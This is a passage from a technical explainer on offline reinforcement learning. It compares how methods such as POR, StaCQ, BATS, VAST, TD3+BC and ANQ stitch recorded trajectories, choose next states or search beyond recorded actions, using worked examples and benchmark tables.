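Raising α lets a few transitions dominate training, so it does not solve the problem. Park and colleagues give the example of one transition with weight e¹⁰ among others with weight e². If there are a thousand others, the single transition carries 75% of the total weight. Measured by effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,001 transitions are equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted ones. On the smallest dataset for a large ant maze, Park and colleagues found severe overfitting at α = 3. Capping the weights reduces this dominance but brings back the first problem. Mao and colleagues note that methods with stable weights often fail to suppress poor actions when these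 dominate the dataset.

### Stitching without a crossing

When trajectories do not cross, stitching depends on how the networks generalise. The value function has to give similar values to similar states, so that a good outcome on one trajectory raises the values along another that passes close by. The policy then has to produce reasonable actions in states that lie on neither trajectory.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested how well value functions do this. They built a grid world in which an agent carries boxes to targets using six actions: four moves, lifting and dropping. They trained agents on some tasks, then tested them on others that required the agents to combine what they had learned.

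| | Quarters | Few-to-Many |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | Move all boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the board | Move some of the boxes, while the rest start on targets |
| Test task | Move all boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter | Move all of the boxes |
| Stitching | Exact: two familiar moves share a halfway point | Generalised: no shared halfway point |
| States during the test | Open: the agent is likely to reach unfamiliar ones | Closed: all of them occur in training |

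They compared two ways of learning values. Temporal-difference methods train on the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, as in all the earlier examples of successful stitching. Monte Carlo methods train on the rewards that actually followed in the same run. The usual view is that only temporal-difference methods can stitch.

The Quarters test, on a 6×6 board, partly supports that view. With one box, the temporal-difference method DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing. The Monte Carlo methods, contrastive RL and C-learning, did much worse on the test than in training. But DQN also got worse as the number of boxes grew, and its test success rate with four boxes was 0%. Typically, the agent failed after carrying one box diagonally before the others had reached the halfway quarter. This left the boxes in an arrangement that never occurred in training, and the agent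 did not recover.

In Few-to-Many the Monte Carlo methods did much better. On a 5×5 board, agents trained to move two of three boxes had to move all three. The temporal-difference version of DQN did almost as well on the test as in training, and contrastive RL and both versions of C-learning lost only a little. The Monte Carlo version of DQN was the exception, and the paper suggests that it explored too little. Contrastive RL also did well after training on moving three boxes out of four. Monte Carlo methods don't pass values from one run to another, so the paper suggests that the stitching happens in the network's internal representation, where the new task is similar to familiar ones.

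The size of the value network mattered more than the choice between the two ways of learning. The standard network had two layers of 256 units. The large one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each, and roughly a hundred times as many weights. It narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method. *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, the later version of the paper, draws the same conclusion and adds that the advantage of temporal-difference learning shrinks as networks grow. However, the 2025 experiments varied the size only in Few-to-Many, where every state in the test is familiar, so they do not show that a larger network would let DQN succeed on the Quarters test with four boxes.

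These agents also learned online, from 500 million steps of their own experience. They chose discrete actions directly from the learned values, without a separate policy network. The results are therefore relevant to stitching in general, but they don't show how well advantage-weighted cloning stitches from a fixed dataset, where the policy network also has to generalise.

Park and colleagues measured how far the actions of implicit Q-learning policies were from an expert's on three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same source, and the states the policy reached when it ran. They then trained the policies further online. In many of the six tasks, this reduced only the third error. The third error was also the best predictor of performance. In those tasks, the policies seem to have already learned most of what they could about states like the recorded ones.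 They lost performance in unfamiliar states, where the tabular limit does not apply.

### Letting nearby states share actions

One remedy is to make the policy treat nearby states as if their trajectories crossed. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* does this for robots that have a few expert demonstrations and a larger amount of other data, such as undirected play or failed attempts. The method, RISE, gives expert transitions a reward of 1 and all others 0, so actions that lead back to states the expert can handle get higher values. Otherwise it is the same as IDQL, in which a diffusion model trained to clone the recorded actions proposes several candidates and a critic picks one.

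Plain IDQL stitched poorly on this data. The authors found that the critic was accurate for actions close to the recorded ones and often pointed to a better action nearby. The diffusion clone had overfitted, though, and its proposals covered too narrow a range to include that action. RISE widens the range in two ways:

- A penalty on the largest amount by which each layer of the network can stretch its input. This limits how fast the policy's output can change from one state to the next.
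- Extra training data for the clone. If two recorded states are closer than a threshold, each one also receives the action recorded at the other. For camera images, the distance comes from a large pretrained vision model.

The second technique adds arrows to the graph of recorded transitions. Each new arrow pairs a state with an action recorded in a nearby state. The dataset doesn't include the result of taking that action in this exact state, so the method relies on the critic's estimate of its value.

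The table gives success rates in percent for some of the tasks. The last three rows are from a real robot.

| Task | Extra data | Clone of expert data | Clone of all data | IDQL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece assembly | Play | 14.7 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Piece assembly with tipping | Play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 51.3 |
| Threading | Play | 17.3 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Piece assembly with tipping | Failed attempts | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
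| Square peg | Failed attempts | 8.0 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Lampshade | Play | 17.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Cloth folding | Play | 0.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| One-leg assembly | Failed attempts | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

IDQL and RISE learn from the same data with the same kind of critic, so the difference in their results comes from the smoothing. A separate test on piece assembly confirmed that the penalty and the extra data each helped. The gains were largest when data were scarce, which makes sense because recorded states are then further apart and trajectories are harder to connect.

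RISE picks the highest-valued proposal from an unweighted clone, so these results do not measure advantage-weighted cloning. The second technique, sharing actions between neighbours, could also cause problems for a weighted clone that outputs a single action, because it gives the clone more actions to average. If the neighbours passed an obstacle on opposite sides, the average action could lead into it.

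Smoothing also makes actions less precise. Threading and cloth folding, which the authors class as fine-precision tasks, improved by only 13 and 8 percentage points. The authors warn that users must know which parts of a task need exact actions and which can tolerate borrowed ones. They also found cases where the expert data and the other data still did not overlap after smoothing, so the policy had no route from one to the other.

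## Can a policy do better by choosing the next state instead of the action?

RISE loosens the limit by letting nearby states share their recorded actions. State-stitching goes further by first choosing the next state, then working out an action that leads there. On the 5×5 grid, this cut the shortest route from eight moves to five, but that example took as given which cells were adjacent and which move reached each of them. A robot has to learn both from the recordings.

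### A guide that proposes states and an executor that reaches them

Xu and colleagues turned state-stitching into an algorithm called Policy-guided Offline RL (POR), which trains three networks on recorded transitions. One is a value function with the loss

```
L_V = E_(s,r,s′)~data [ w · (r + γV(s′) − V(s))² ]

where w = τ if r + γV(s′) ≥ V(s), and w = 1 − τ otherwise
```

This applies the expectile regression of implicit Q-learning directly to next states, without a Q function. The loss does not include actions, so the values of unrecorded actions cannot distort it.

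The second network is the guide policy g, which takes the current state and proposes the next one. Xu and colleagues give two ways to train it:

```
Penalised guide:  maximise E_(s,s′)~data   [ V(g(s)) + α log g(s′|s) ]

Weighted guide:   maximise E_(s,r,s′)~data [ exp(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) · log g(s′|s) ]
```

The third network, the execute policy π(a|s, s′), is trained to predict which action took the agent from s to s′. Training maximises the average of log π(a|s, s′) over the recorded transitions, regardless of whether s′ was a good state to move to, although Xu and colleagues also weight this loss when the data are poor. At run time, the guide outputs a next state g(s), and the agent takes the most likely action under the execute policy for the pair (s, g(s)).

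The execute policy produces new actions by generalising. On the 5×5 grid, no recorded step goes from (1,0) to (2,1), but the stray transition from (3,0) to (4,1) is a diagonal move. If the execute policy has learned that raising both coordinates by 1 requires a diagonal move, it can make that move at (1,0).

Without such generalisation, POR would not stitch states. The weighted guide policy is advantage-weighted cloning with next states in place of actions. In the tabular case, it outputs only states that followed s in the data, and the execute policy takes only actions recorded at s, so POR does action-stitching and has the same limit as before.

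The penalised guide has the opposite problem. Suppose the only recorded next state has value −7 and the goal has value 0. If the guide gives the recorded state probability p, its objective is −7p + α log p, which is largest at p = α/7. At α = 1, a tabular guide would therefore propose the goal six times out of seven, even though no single move leads there. A neural network with a suitable α can instead propose states close to the recorded next states but shifted towards higher values.

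### An error bound with three terms

Xu and colleagues bound the distance between POR's action and the optimal action a*:

```
‖π(s, g(s)) − a*‖  ≤  (L₁ + L₂) ‖g(s) − s′‖  +  ‖a_g − a*‖  +  ε
```

Here s′ is a state recorded after s, a_g is the action that would lead to g(s), and ε is the execute policy's largest error on the recorded transitions. L₁ limits how quickly the action needed to reach a target changes as the target moves. L₂ limits how quickly the execute policy's output changes.

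The proof moves the target from g(s) to s′ and back. Moving it to s′ changes the execute policy's output by at most L₂ times the distance between g(s) and s′. With s′ as the target, the output is within ε of the recorded action. Moving the target back to g(s) changes the action needed to reach it by at most L₁ times the same distance, and that needed action is a_g. The remaining gap is between a_g and a*.

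For example, if L₁ and L₂ are both 2, the proposal is 0.1 from a recorded next state and ε is 0.05, the execute policy misses a_g by at most 0.45. The first term favours proposals close to the data, the second may favour more ambitious ones, and α sets the balance. To bound the loss over a whole episode, Xu and colleagues multiply the largest value of the sum by the episode's length.

The bound assumes that some action a_g leads from s to g(s). If a wall separates the two states, a_g does not exist and the bound doesn't apply.

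### How well POR did in 2022

Xu and colleagues tested POR on 18 D4RL datasets, and it scored highest on 11. The table compares it with implicit Q-learning.

| Datasets | Implicit Q-learning | POR |
|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes, mean of 6 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
| Large ant maze, diverse data | 47.5 | 73.4 |
| Locomotion, mean of 12 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 66.2 | 98.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 91.5 | 90.0 |

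POR is ahead on all six ant mazes. Its lead in locomotion is smaller and less widespread than the reported means suggest. The mean given for implicit Q-learning is 57.6, but the individual scores listed average 59.8, so the gap is about six points instead of eight. About 70% of that gap comes from two datasets, hopper-medium and the random data from a two-legged running robot.

On hopper-medium-expert, POR scored lower than every other method with a score listed in the paper. Cloning the top 10% of runs scored 110.9. The dataset already includes an expert's runs, so a learner has little need for new transitions.

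Xu and colleagues only conjecture that POR's success comes from generalising outside the data. To support this, they plot the guide's proposed states alongside the recorded next states for two datasets. The two sets partly overlap, and the proposals outside the overlap have higher values than the recorded states. The plots do not show whether the robot reached the proposed states. POR also learns its values differently from implicit Q-learning, so some of the gain may come from that difference.

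Separating the guide from the execute policy also makes it possible to retrain the guide alone. Xu and colleagues trained the execute policy on a small, high-quality hopper dataset, then retrained only the guide after adding a large amount of poorer data. The score rose to 99, close to the maximum for that robot. The guide's training doesn't use actions, so the extra data could be video. In a four-room maze, the team reused one execute policy for new tasks, such as collecting a key before going to the goal, by retraining the guide with a new reward.

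### Values that count the shortcuts

POR's values leave out the shortcuts that its policy can take, like those of the state-stitching walker who sometimes needed six moves instead of five. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes the shortcuts in the values. It calls a state s′ reachable from s if some action leads from s to s′, and learns the value of moving between states:

```
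Q(s, s′) ← (1 − η) Q(s, s′) + η [ r(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, s″) ]

where the maximum covers recorded states s″ that are reachable from s′
```

On the grid, (2,2) is now worth −2 instead of −4, because the walker can go diagonally through (3,3) to the goal. The cell (3,1), which was also worth −4, is now worth −3. So the walker always prefers (2,2) at that point and finds a five-move route every time.

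In any deterministic environment, as in the 10×10 maze, this policy is never worse than the batch-constrained one. To guarantee an optimal policy, the method needs data on every state instead of every state-action pair. On the grid, that means 25 cells instead of 144 combinations of cell and move. However, the learner must know which states are reachable and what reward each unrecorded transition would earn.

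StaCQ, the deep-learning version, uses an inverse dynamics model to estimate the action that leads from s to s′, and a forward dynamics model to predict the state that action produces. If the predicted state is close enough to s′ in every dimension, StaCQ treats s′ as reachable. A third model estimates the reward where necessary. The policy then learns to choose actions whose predicted next state has a high value and is close to the best reachable recorded state.

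StaCQ scored higher than implicit Q-learning across nine locomotion datasets (813.4 against 692.6 in total) but lower on the six ant mazes (309.6 against 378.0). Its scores also varied widely between runs on four of the six mazes. The paper suggests that implicit Q-learning did better on the mazes because it extracts its policy by advantage weighting.

POR's total on the same six mazes is 457.1. One state-stitching method therefore scored higher than implicit Q-learning in the mazes and another scored lower, so choosing states instead of actions doesn't explain the difference by itself.

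### Adding the missing transitions to the data

Another approach changes the dataset instead of the policy's training. A program generates transitions that join recorded trajectories, and an ordinary method then learns from the enlarged dataset. As with the bridges in *NEEDLEWORK*, the limit applies to this larger dataset.

The method closest to the graph picture comes from Char, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *BATS*. They treat the recorded transitions as a table and add to it in rounds:

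1. Solve the table exactly, which gives a value for every state and the best policy so far.
2. Look for pairs of states that might be worth joining. If a recorded route of a few steps leads to s′ from a close neighbour of s, a similar route probably exists from s. The pair is a candidate only if s′ is more valuable than the state the current policy would reach in the same number of steps.
3. Search for a sequence of actions that leads from s to s′ according to a learned dynamics model.
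4. Add the sequence to the table if it ends close enough to s′, with a penalty on its reward that grows with the remaining gap.

Finally, they run the best policy in the table and clone the trajectories it produces. Most of the steps are real, so long trajectories stay accurate. In a test with a car that must climb out of a valley, the actions of one stitched trajectory took the real car almost exactly where the table predicted. Running the same actions through the learned model alone led to a huge error within 100 steps.

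If the penalty is at least as large as the difference in value between the target state and the state the agent actually reaches, the table's values are lower bounds on the policy's true values. Adding the penalty instead of subtracting it gives upper bounds. The proof assumes that the models are accurate and that the cloned policy copies the table's policy perfectly.

In the small, medium and large Maze2D tasks, BATS followed by cloning scored 141.8, 133.6 and 107.7, while cloning the original data scored 3.8, 30.3 and 5.0. In the small and medium mazes, many of the competing methods reached the goal but then left it, because the recordings contain few examples of staying there, whereas BATS could plan how to stay. In the large maze, COMBO, which trains partly on short simulated runs, scored higher than BATS, at 150.3.

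Three other methods use the same general approach. *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces single steps, while *DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) and *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generate longer bridges with diffusion models.

| Method | States it joins | Source of the new actions | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATS | A state and a more valuable recorded one, a few steps away | Search in a dynamics model | Tolerance and reward penalty |
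| Trajectory Stitching | A state and a more valuable recorded one, one step away | Inverse dynamics model | The new next state must be at least as likely to follow as the recorded one |
| DiffStitch | The end of a low-return trajectory and the start of a high-return one | Inverse dynamics model, applied to generated states | A forward model must agree with every generated step |
| ASTRO | The end of a segment and a state a set number of steps away | A planner that takes into account how far its plan would miss | The new data contain the states a dynamics model predicts, not the planned ones |

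Trajectory Stitching helps cloning most when the data mix good and bad behaviour. On hopper-medium-expert, the clone's score rose from 62.3 to 94.8. On data from expert policies, where there was little to improve, scores hardly changed. On the three medium-replay datasets, which record a policy's whole training history, the average rose from 34.3 to 50.5, still well short of implicit Q-learning's 70.9. The paper reports the best of several saved versions of each clone, and an offline learner couldn't pick that version without testing them.

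DiffStitch is meant to help other offline methods as well as cloning. It raised implicit Q-learning's locomotion average from 79.5 to 83.8. But SynthER, which generates individual transitions without trying to join trajectories, reached 83.1, so most of this gain may come from simply having more data. With TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with a cloning penalty, DiffStitch had a clearer lead over SynthER, 80.2 to 75.8.

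The augmented data also can't replace the recorded data. On one running-robot dataset, Li and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning scored 94.4 when trained on four parts recorded data to one part augmented data, but −0.5 when trained on augmented data alone. They suggest that the augmented data are too noisy.

Yu and colleagues also tested ASTRO on OGBench, a harder collection of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The navigation datasets consist of short fragments, so reaching a distant goal requires stitching. Over eight OGBench tasks, adding ASTRO's new trajectories raised the mean score from 22.2 to 30.3 for implicit Q-learning and from 37.0 to 48.2 for FQL, an actor-critic method with a flow policy. DiffStitch raised each score by less than two points. In the giant ant maze, however, implicit Q-learning scored zero with or without ASTRO's trajectories.

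### Choosing how far ahead to aim

POR and StaCQ choose a state one step ahead, so the value of a goal 100 steps away passes through 100 estimates, each of which can add an error. Updating values over several steps at a time is one remedy, but using a fixed number of steps can prevent stitching.

The update has to be short where trajectories cross, but it can be long elsewhere. In the x/y dataset, every run that took y at s reached the junction m after one move and then used the slow exit, which takes 20 moves. A five-step update along those runs includes four moves of the slow exit, with 16 still to go, so it values y at −21. A one-step update stops at m, where the learner can switch to the quick exit, so it values y at −3.

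Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, let the algorithm choose the number of steps. Their method, VAST, learns a function G(s, s_k, k), the discounted reward collected on the way from s to a state s_k that the agent reaches after exactly k steps. The value of a state is then

```
V(s) = max over k and s_k of [ G(s, s_k, k) + γᵏ V(s_k) ]
```

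G needs k as an input because an agent can reach the same state directly or after a detour. Without k, G would give both routes the same number.

A stitching policy jointly outputs a subgoal s_k and a horizon k. Zheng and colleagues train it by advantage-weighted cloning on pairs of states from the same trajectory. They replace the exact maximum with an expectile because the maximum is hard to compute over continuous states. An execute policy, trained by cloning, outputs several candidate actions for reaching the subgoal, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value.

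The tabular limit also applies to VAST. In a table, its subgoals come from trajectories that passed through s, and its execute policy proposes only actions recorded at s. VAST joins trajectories through its values, as implicit Q-learning does. Any new actions have to come from its networks' generalisation, as in POR.

Zheng and colleagues compared VAST with eight other methods on 50 OGBench tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, with five tasks in each group.

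| Group of tasks | VAST | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Scene with several objects | 61 | 60 |
| One cube | 98 | 97 |
| Two cubes | 75 | 67 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 46 | 31 |
| Large ant maze | 81 | 93 |
| Giant ant maze | 20 | 37 |
| Three cubes | 17 | 13 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 0 |
| 4×5 button puzzle | 20 | 20 |
| 4×6 button puzzle | 8 | 4 |

VAST has the best overall average, about 43% against 37% for the next method, but it lost in both ant mazes, which are standard tests of stitching. Most of the harder tasks remain unsolved. VAST succeeded more than 10% of the time on only three of the 20 tasks in the last four task groups.

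Choosing the horizon seems to have helped. In two manipulation tasks, performance improved as Zheng and colleagues raised the maximum k from 5, and the best results usually came with a maximum between 10 and 50. But using the Q function to choose among several actions also helped, and VAST has more parameters than the four methods whose size they report, so its overall lead can't be attributed to the choice of subgoals alone.

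### Unreachable states and wrong actions

Choosing a valuable state as the target doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, and the mistake does more damage if it also affects the values. Suppose StaCQ wrongly treated the goal on the 5×5 grid as one move from (2,0). The value of the start would rise from −5 to −3, and the walker would head to (2,0) for a move that doesn't exist. POR could also wrongly propose the goal as the next state from (2,0), but it learns its values only from recorded transitions, so the error would not affect the value of the start.

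Straight-line distance is a poor guide to reachability, since two points on either side of a wall are close together but may be many steps apart. ASTRO therefore learns a representation in which the distance between two states approximates the number of steps between them. On four OGBench navigation tasks, FQL averaged 18.6 without new trajectories and 36.8 with ASTRO. When Yu and colleagues instead chose targets by straight-line distance from pre-generated runs, the average fell to 25.9, barely better than the 24.6 with random targets.

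Even when the target state is reachable, the agent needs the right action to get there. The term ε in POR's bound covers the execute policy's error on recorded transitions, but a proposed state may lie some way from those. Yu and colleagues tested this by generating the states first and inferring the actions with an inverse dynamics model. The average on the same four tasks fell to 22.2. In a maze with a humanoid robot, adding these trajectories lowered the score from 17.5 to 11.5.

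Different actions can also lead to the same state but earn different rewards. A method that values only the pair (s, s′) can't distinguish between them, and the theory behind StaCQ assumes that the reward depends on the action only through the next state. Char and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in the car task. Their planner tried only to reach the next state as accurately as possible, so it occasionally used a burst of power that reduced the reward more than necessary, though the car still got out of the valley.

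Choosing the next state gets harder as states become more complex. Xu and colleagues warn that the guide's predictions may be poor when states have many dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

### Giving an action credit for luck

If transitions are random, choosing the next state has a deeper problem, because the agent controls its action but not which state it reaches. Suppose the dataset contains a safe action and a gamble at state s, each taken 50 times. There is no immediate reward, and γ = 1.

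| Action | Times recorded | Next state | Value of next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | Good | 6 |
| Gamble | 10 | Excellent | 10 |
| Gamble | 40 | Bad | 0 |

The safe action is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so an agent should always choose the safe action.

POR's weighted guide multiplies the frequency of each next state by the exponential of its value, leaving out a factor that is the same for all three:

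```
Excellent:  0.1 × e¹⁰ = 2,203
Good:       0.5 × e⁶  =   202
Bad:        0.4 × e⁰  =     0.4
```

The guide therefore picks the excellent state as the target 92% of the time. The gamble is the only recorded action that led there, so the execute policy takes it. The resulting policy earns about 2.3 on average, less than the 4 earned by plain cloning, which takes each action half the time.

The value of s is also too high. The expectile of the three outcomes is 6.67 at τ = 0.9 and 9.44 at τ = 0.99, although no policy can earn more than 6 on average from s. This error also raises the values of states that lead to s, so the agent may take a detour to reach a gamble.

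Implicit Q-learning avoids this mistake, as it did with the risky exit, by averaging over each action's outcomes first. It gives the safe action a value of 6 and the gamble a value of 2, and with α = 1 its policy chooses the safe action 98% of the time.

More data would not help POR, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities. State-constrained Q-learning would make the same choice if it treated the excellent state as reachable, but its guarantees apply only to deterministic environments. BATS also assumes deterministic transitions, and Char and colleagues leave random ones to future work. VAST's Q function averages over outcomes, but if the stitching policy chooses the excellent state as the subgoal, the execute policy may propose only gambles, with no better action among them to select.

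The simulated robots in these benchmarks respond deterministically to each action, so the scores don't show how much this bias would hurt performance in practice. It could matter a lot in medicine, where two patients in the same recorded state can respond differently to the same treatment. A guide that targets the best recorded recovery might recommend a treatment that usually fails.

To correct the bias, the agent has to weight the value of each possible next state by the probability that its action leads there. The sum of these weighted values is the expected value of the action, Q(s, a). So in a random environment, a method that chooses states still has to evaluate actions.

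## Can a policy do better by searching beyond the recorded actions?

A learned Q function gives a value for any action, recorded or not. Weighted cloning uses these values only to rate recorded actions. Other methods also use them to search for better actions, and must stop the search before it reaches actions whose values are only guesses.

### Combining the value gradient with cloning

The most common approach trains the policy to output actions with high Q and penalises it for departing from the recorded action:

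```
maximise  E_(s,a)~data [ Q(s, π(s)) − λ (π(s) − a)² ]
```

The first term moves π(s) in the direction that increases Q, even if no recorded action lies that way. The second is ordinary cloning by squared error. Park and colleagues call this DDPG+BC and write the cloning term as α log π(a|s), which is equivalent for a Gaussian policy of fixed width. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduced the best-known version, TD3+BC, by adding the cloning term to TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

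Suppose the recorded actions at some state are 0.2 and 0.4, equally often, and the learned value is Q(a) = −(a − 0.9)². Averaged over the two actions, the penalty is λ(a − 0.3)² plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

```
−2(a − 0.9) − 2λ(a − 0.3) = 0

a = (0.9 + 0.3λ) / (1 + λ)
```

At λ = 1 the policy outputs 0.6, well outside the recorded range, and its output exceeds 0.4 whenever λ is below 5. Weighted cloning outputs 0.383 at α = 10 and never exceeds 0.4 for any α.

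If the learned curve is right, 0.6 is by far the better action, but the data constrain Q only at 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the true value follows the learned curve up to 0.5, then drops by 0.4 for each further increase of 0.1 in the action, perhaps because a gripper starts to crush the object it is holding.

| Method | Action | Value if the learned curve is right | Value if it drops beyond 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
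| λ = 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.76 |
| λ = 1 | 0.6 | −0.09 | −0.56 |
| λ = 2 | 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| λ = 5 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Weighted cloning, α = 10 | 0.383 | −0.267 | −0.267 |

With the drop, the step to 0.6 is worth −0.56, less than either recorded action (−0.49 and −0.25). The best λ in the table is 0 in one case and 2 in the other, but the dataset is the same in both, so an offline learner can't tell which to use.

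The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes Q count ten times as much, and λ = 1 then gives 0.845 instead of 0.6. Fujimoto and Gu therefore divide Q by its average absolute value and multiply the result by 2.5. (Their own λ is the factor in front of Q, so a large λ in their paper means weak cloning.)

TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 595.3 for plain cloning and 974.6 for Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method. It trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning (CQL), another standard method, took over four hours. Without the cloning term, it did badly, except on some of the random datasets. Changing the factor of 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but changing it to 1 or 4 lowered scores on some tasks. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a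 de facto standard baseline.

A program can also search after training. Park and colleagues take the action a trained policy proposes and shift it slightly up the value gradient, a ← a + β∇Q(s, a). With β = 0.1, this moves the action from 0.383 to about 0.49. They found that this step often improved implicit Q-learning's policies, although it is vulnerable to the same errors in Q.

### The cloning term has its own limit

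Even when the learned value is correct, λ = 1 stops the policy at 0.6, short of the best action at 0.9. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this problem is general. At the best action the value gradient is zero, but the cloning term still pulls towards the data, so the policy settles away from it. In the paper's toy problem, the best action is (0, 0) and the data are centred on (2, 2), and every version of the cloning term tested left the policy between the two.

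The paper's remedy is to replace some of the recorded actions that the policy clones, starting halfway through training. The replacements come from a slowly updated copy of the policy and are used if they lie closer to the direction in which Q rises. In a simplified version of the example with λ = 1, the policy first moves to 0.6. If it then clones 0.6 instead of 0.3, it moves to 0.75, then to 0.825, halving its distance from 0.9 each time.

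If the true value drops beyond 0.5, the same procedure makes things steadily worse. The method therefore gives less weight to a replacement whose estimated value is far from the average at that state. With this safeguard, replacement raised TD3+BC's average on nine locomotion datasets from 75.3 to 87.7. Without it, the average was 74.3, mainly because scores fell on the datasets that include expert runs. A variant that only discarded recorded actions pointing away from the value gradient reached 78.7, so most of the full method's gain came from new actions.

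### Four ways to restrict the search

Mao and colleagues, in their paper on neighbourhood constraints, sort offline methods by the kind of restriction they place on actions.

| Constraint | What it allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Policies whose action probabilities are close to the behaviour policy's | TD3+BC, CQL |
| Support | Any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than a threshold probability | Deep batch-constrained Q-learning, SPOT |
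| Sample | Only actions recorded at the state | Implicit Q-learning |
| Neighbourhood | Any action within a distance ε of a recorded one | ANQ |

A density constraint limits how often the policy takes each action, while a support constraint only limits which actions it can take. Suppose an excellent action accounts for one in a thousand actions at some state. A support constraint with a threshold of 0.0005 lets the policy take that action every time. The policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy at that state would then be log 1,000, or about 6.9, so a density constraint of KL ≤ 1 would forbid it.

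Mao and colleagues also prove that, under a density constraint, the policy's return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and ε measures the permitted divergence. At γ = 0.99, this bound is larger than the largest possible return unless ε is below 0.000025, so the rare-action example is better evidence of the restriction than this bound is.

Density constraints also differ in how they treat unrecorded actions. In the tabular case, a limit on KL(π‖μ) rules them all out, as it does in weighted cloning. TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action, which is always finite, so the policy may choose any action if the predicted gain is large enough.

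CQL restricts the policy indirectly, by lowering the learned values of actions the policy proposes relative to those of recorded actions. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of this penalty on a task with two cubes. The policy stayed closest to the data at a strength of 2 but succeeded most often at 10. Still stronger penalties reduced success without bringing the policy any closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that these penalties make the values of good and bad actions too similar to tell apart.

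Support constraints are the loosest of the three older constraints, but they require a model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to learn when the data contain several distinct strategies. The neighbourhood constraint is meant to allow roughly the same actions without such a model. Mao and colleagues prove that, given enough recorded actions at a state, the neighbourhoods around those actions cover every action the behaviour policy might take there and extend at most ε beyond them. The number of recorded actions required grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^d for actions with d dimensions, so with eight dimensions, halving ε requires at least 256 times as many recorded actions. Continuous datasets usually have one action per state, so the theorem doesn't show that the two constraints allow similar actions in practice.

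### Searching near each recorded action

ANQ (adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning) adds a local search to implicit Q-learning. Its neighbourhoods have a radius of ε exp(−αA), so the search goes further from poor actions than from good ones. Mao and colleagues reason that expert actions tend to be tightly clustered and need little correction. The algorithm repeats four updates:

1. An auxiliary network takes a recorded state and action and outputs a shift δ. It trains to maximise Q(s, a + δ) minus a penalty of λ exp(αA) times the length of δ.
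2. V(s) moves towards an upper expectile of Q(s, a + δ), the value of the improved actions.
3. Q(s, a) moves towards r + γV(s′), as in implicit Q-learning.
4. The policy clones a + δ instead of a, with exponential advantage weights.

In the example with recorded actions 0.2 and 0.4, take ε = 0.1 and α = 1. The advantages are −0.12 and +0.12, so the radii are 0.113 and 0.089, and the search improves the actions to 0.313 and 0.489. Weighted cloning of these improved actions with an inverse temperature of 10 outputs 0.463. This is above both recorded actions but below the possible drop at 0.5. ANQ is still a form of weighted cloning, so its policy at each state is still limited to mixtures, now of the improved actions.

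The totals below are D4RL scores that Mao and colleagues report.

| Datasets | Implicit Q-learning | ANQ |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, total of 15 | 1033.1 | 1194.5 |
| Ant mazes, total of 6 | 392.4 | 441.6 |

On the three expert datasets, ANQ's combined lead is under five points. Its largest gains are on poorer data, as one would expect if the sample constraint hurts performance most when good actions are missing. On hopper-medium, for example, the score rose from 66.2 to 100.9. ANQ also gained on both large mazes but only tied on one of the medium mazes.

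ANQ's lead over newer methods is smaller. SVR scored 1200.5 on the same locomotion datasets, and STR scored 430.2 on the mazes. Both methods use support constraints.

Widening the set of actions is not enough by itself. When Mao and colleagues replaced ANQ's learned shift with random noise, its total score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 875.4 to 656.7, below implicit Q-learning's 718.8.

They also mixed random and expert recordings in different proportions, keeping the total at a million transitions. ANQ generally did better than CQL, implicit Q-learning and SPOT, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. In another test, they randomly discarded transitions from the ant-maze datasets. ANQ beat implicit Q-learning and SPOT at nearly every discard level, and its lead grew as they discarded more data.

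Lowering λ allows larger shifts. As λ fell, performance first rose and then declined, while the learned values kept growing and in some runs diverged. A likely reason is that the penalty grows linearly with distance, so the search continues for as long as Q rises faster than the penalty. If the network extends a steep upward trend in Q beyond the data, a small λ never stops the search, and the inflated value then enters V and the targets for earlier states.

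Mao and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network of infinite width, the learned value within a neighbourhood can't differ much from the value of the recorded action. This doesn't show that the true value also changes little within that neighbourhood. In the example, the learned curve is just as smooth at 0.6 as at 0.4.

### Making values fall outside the data

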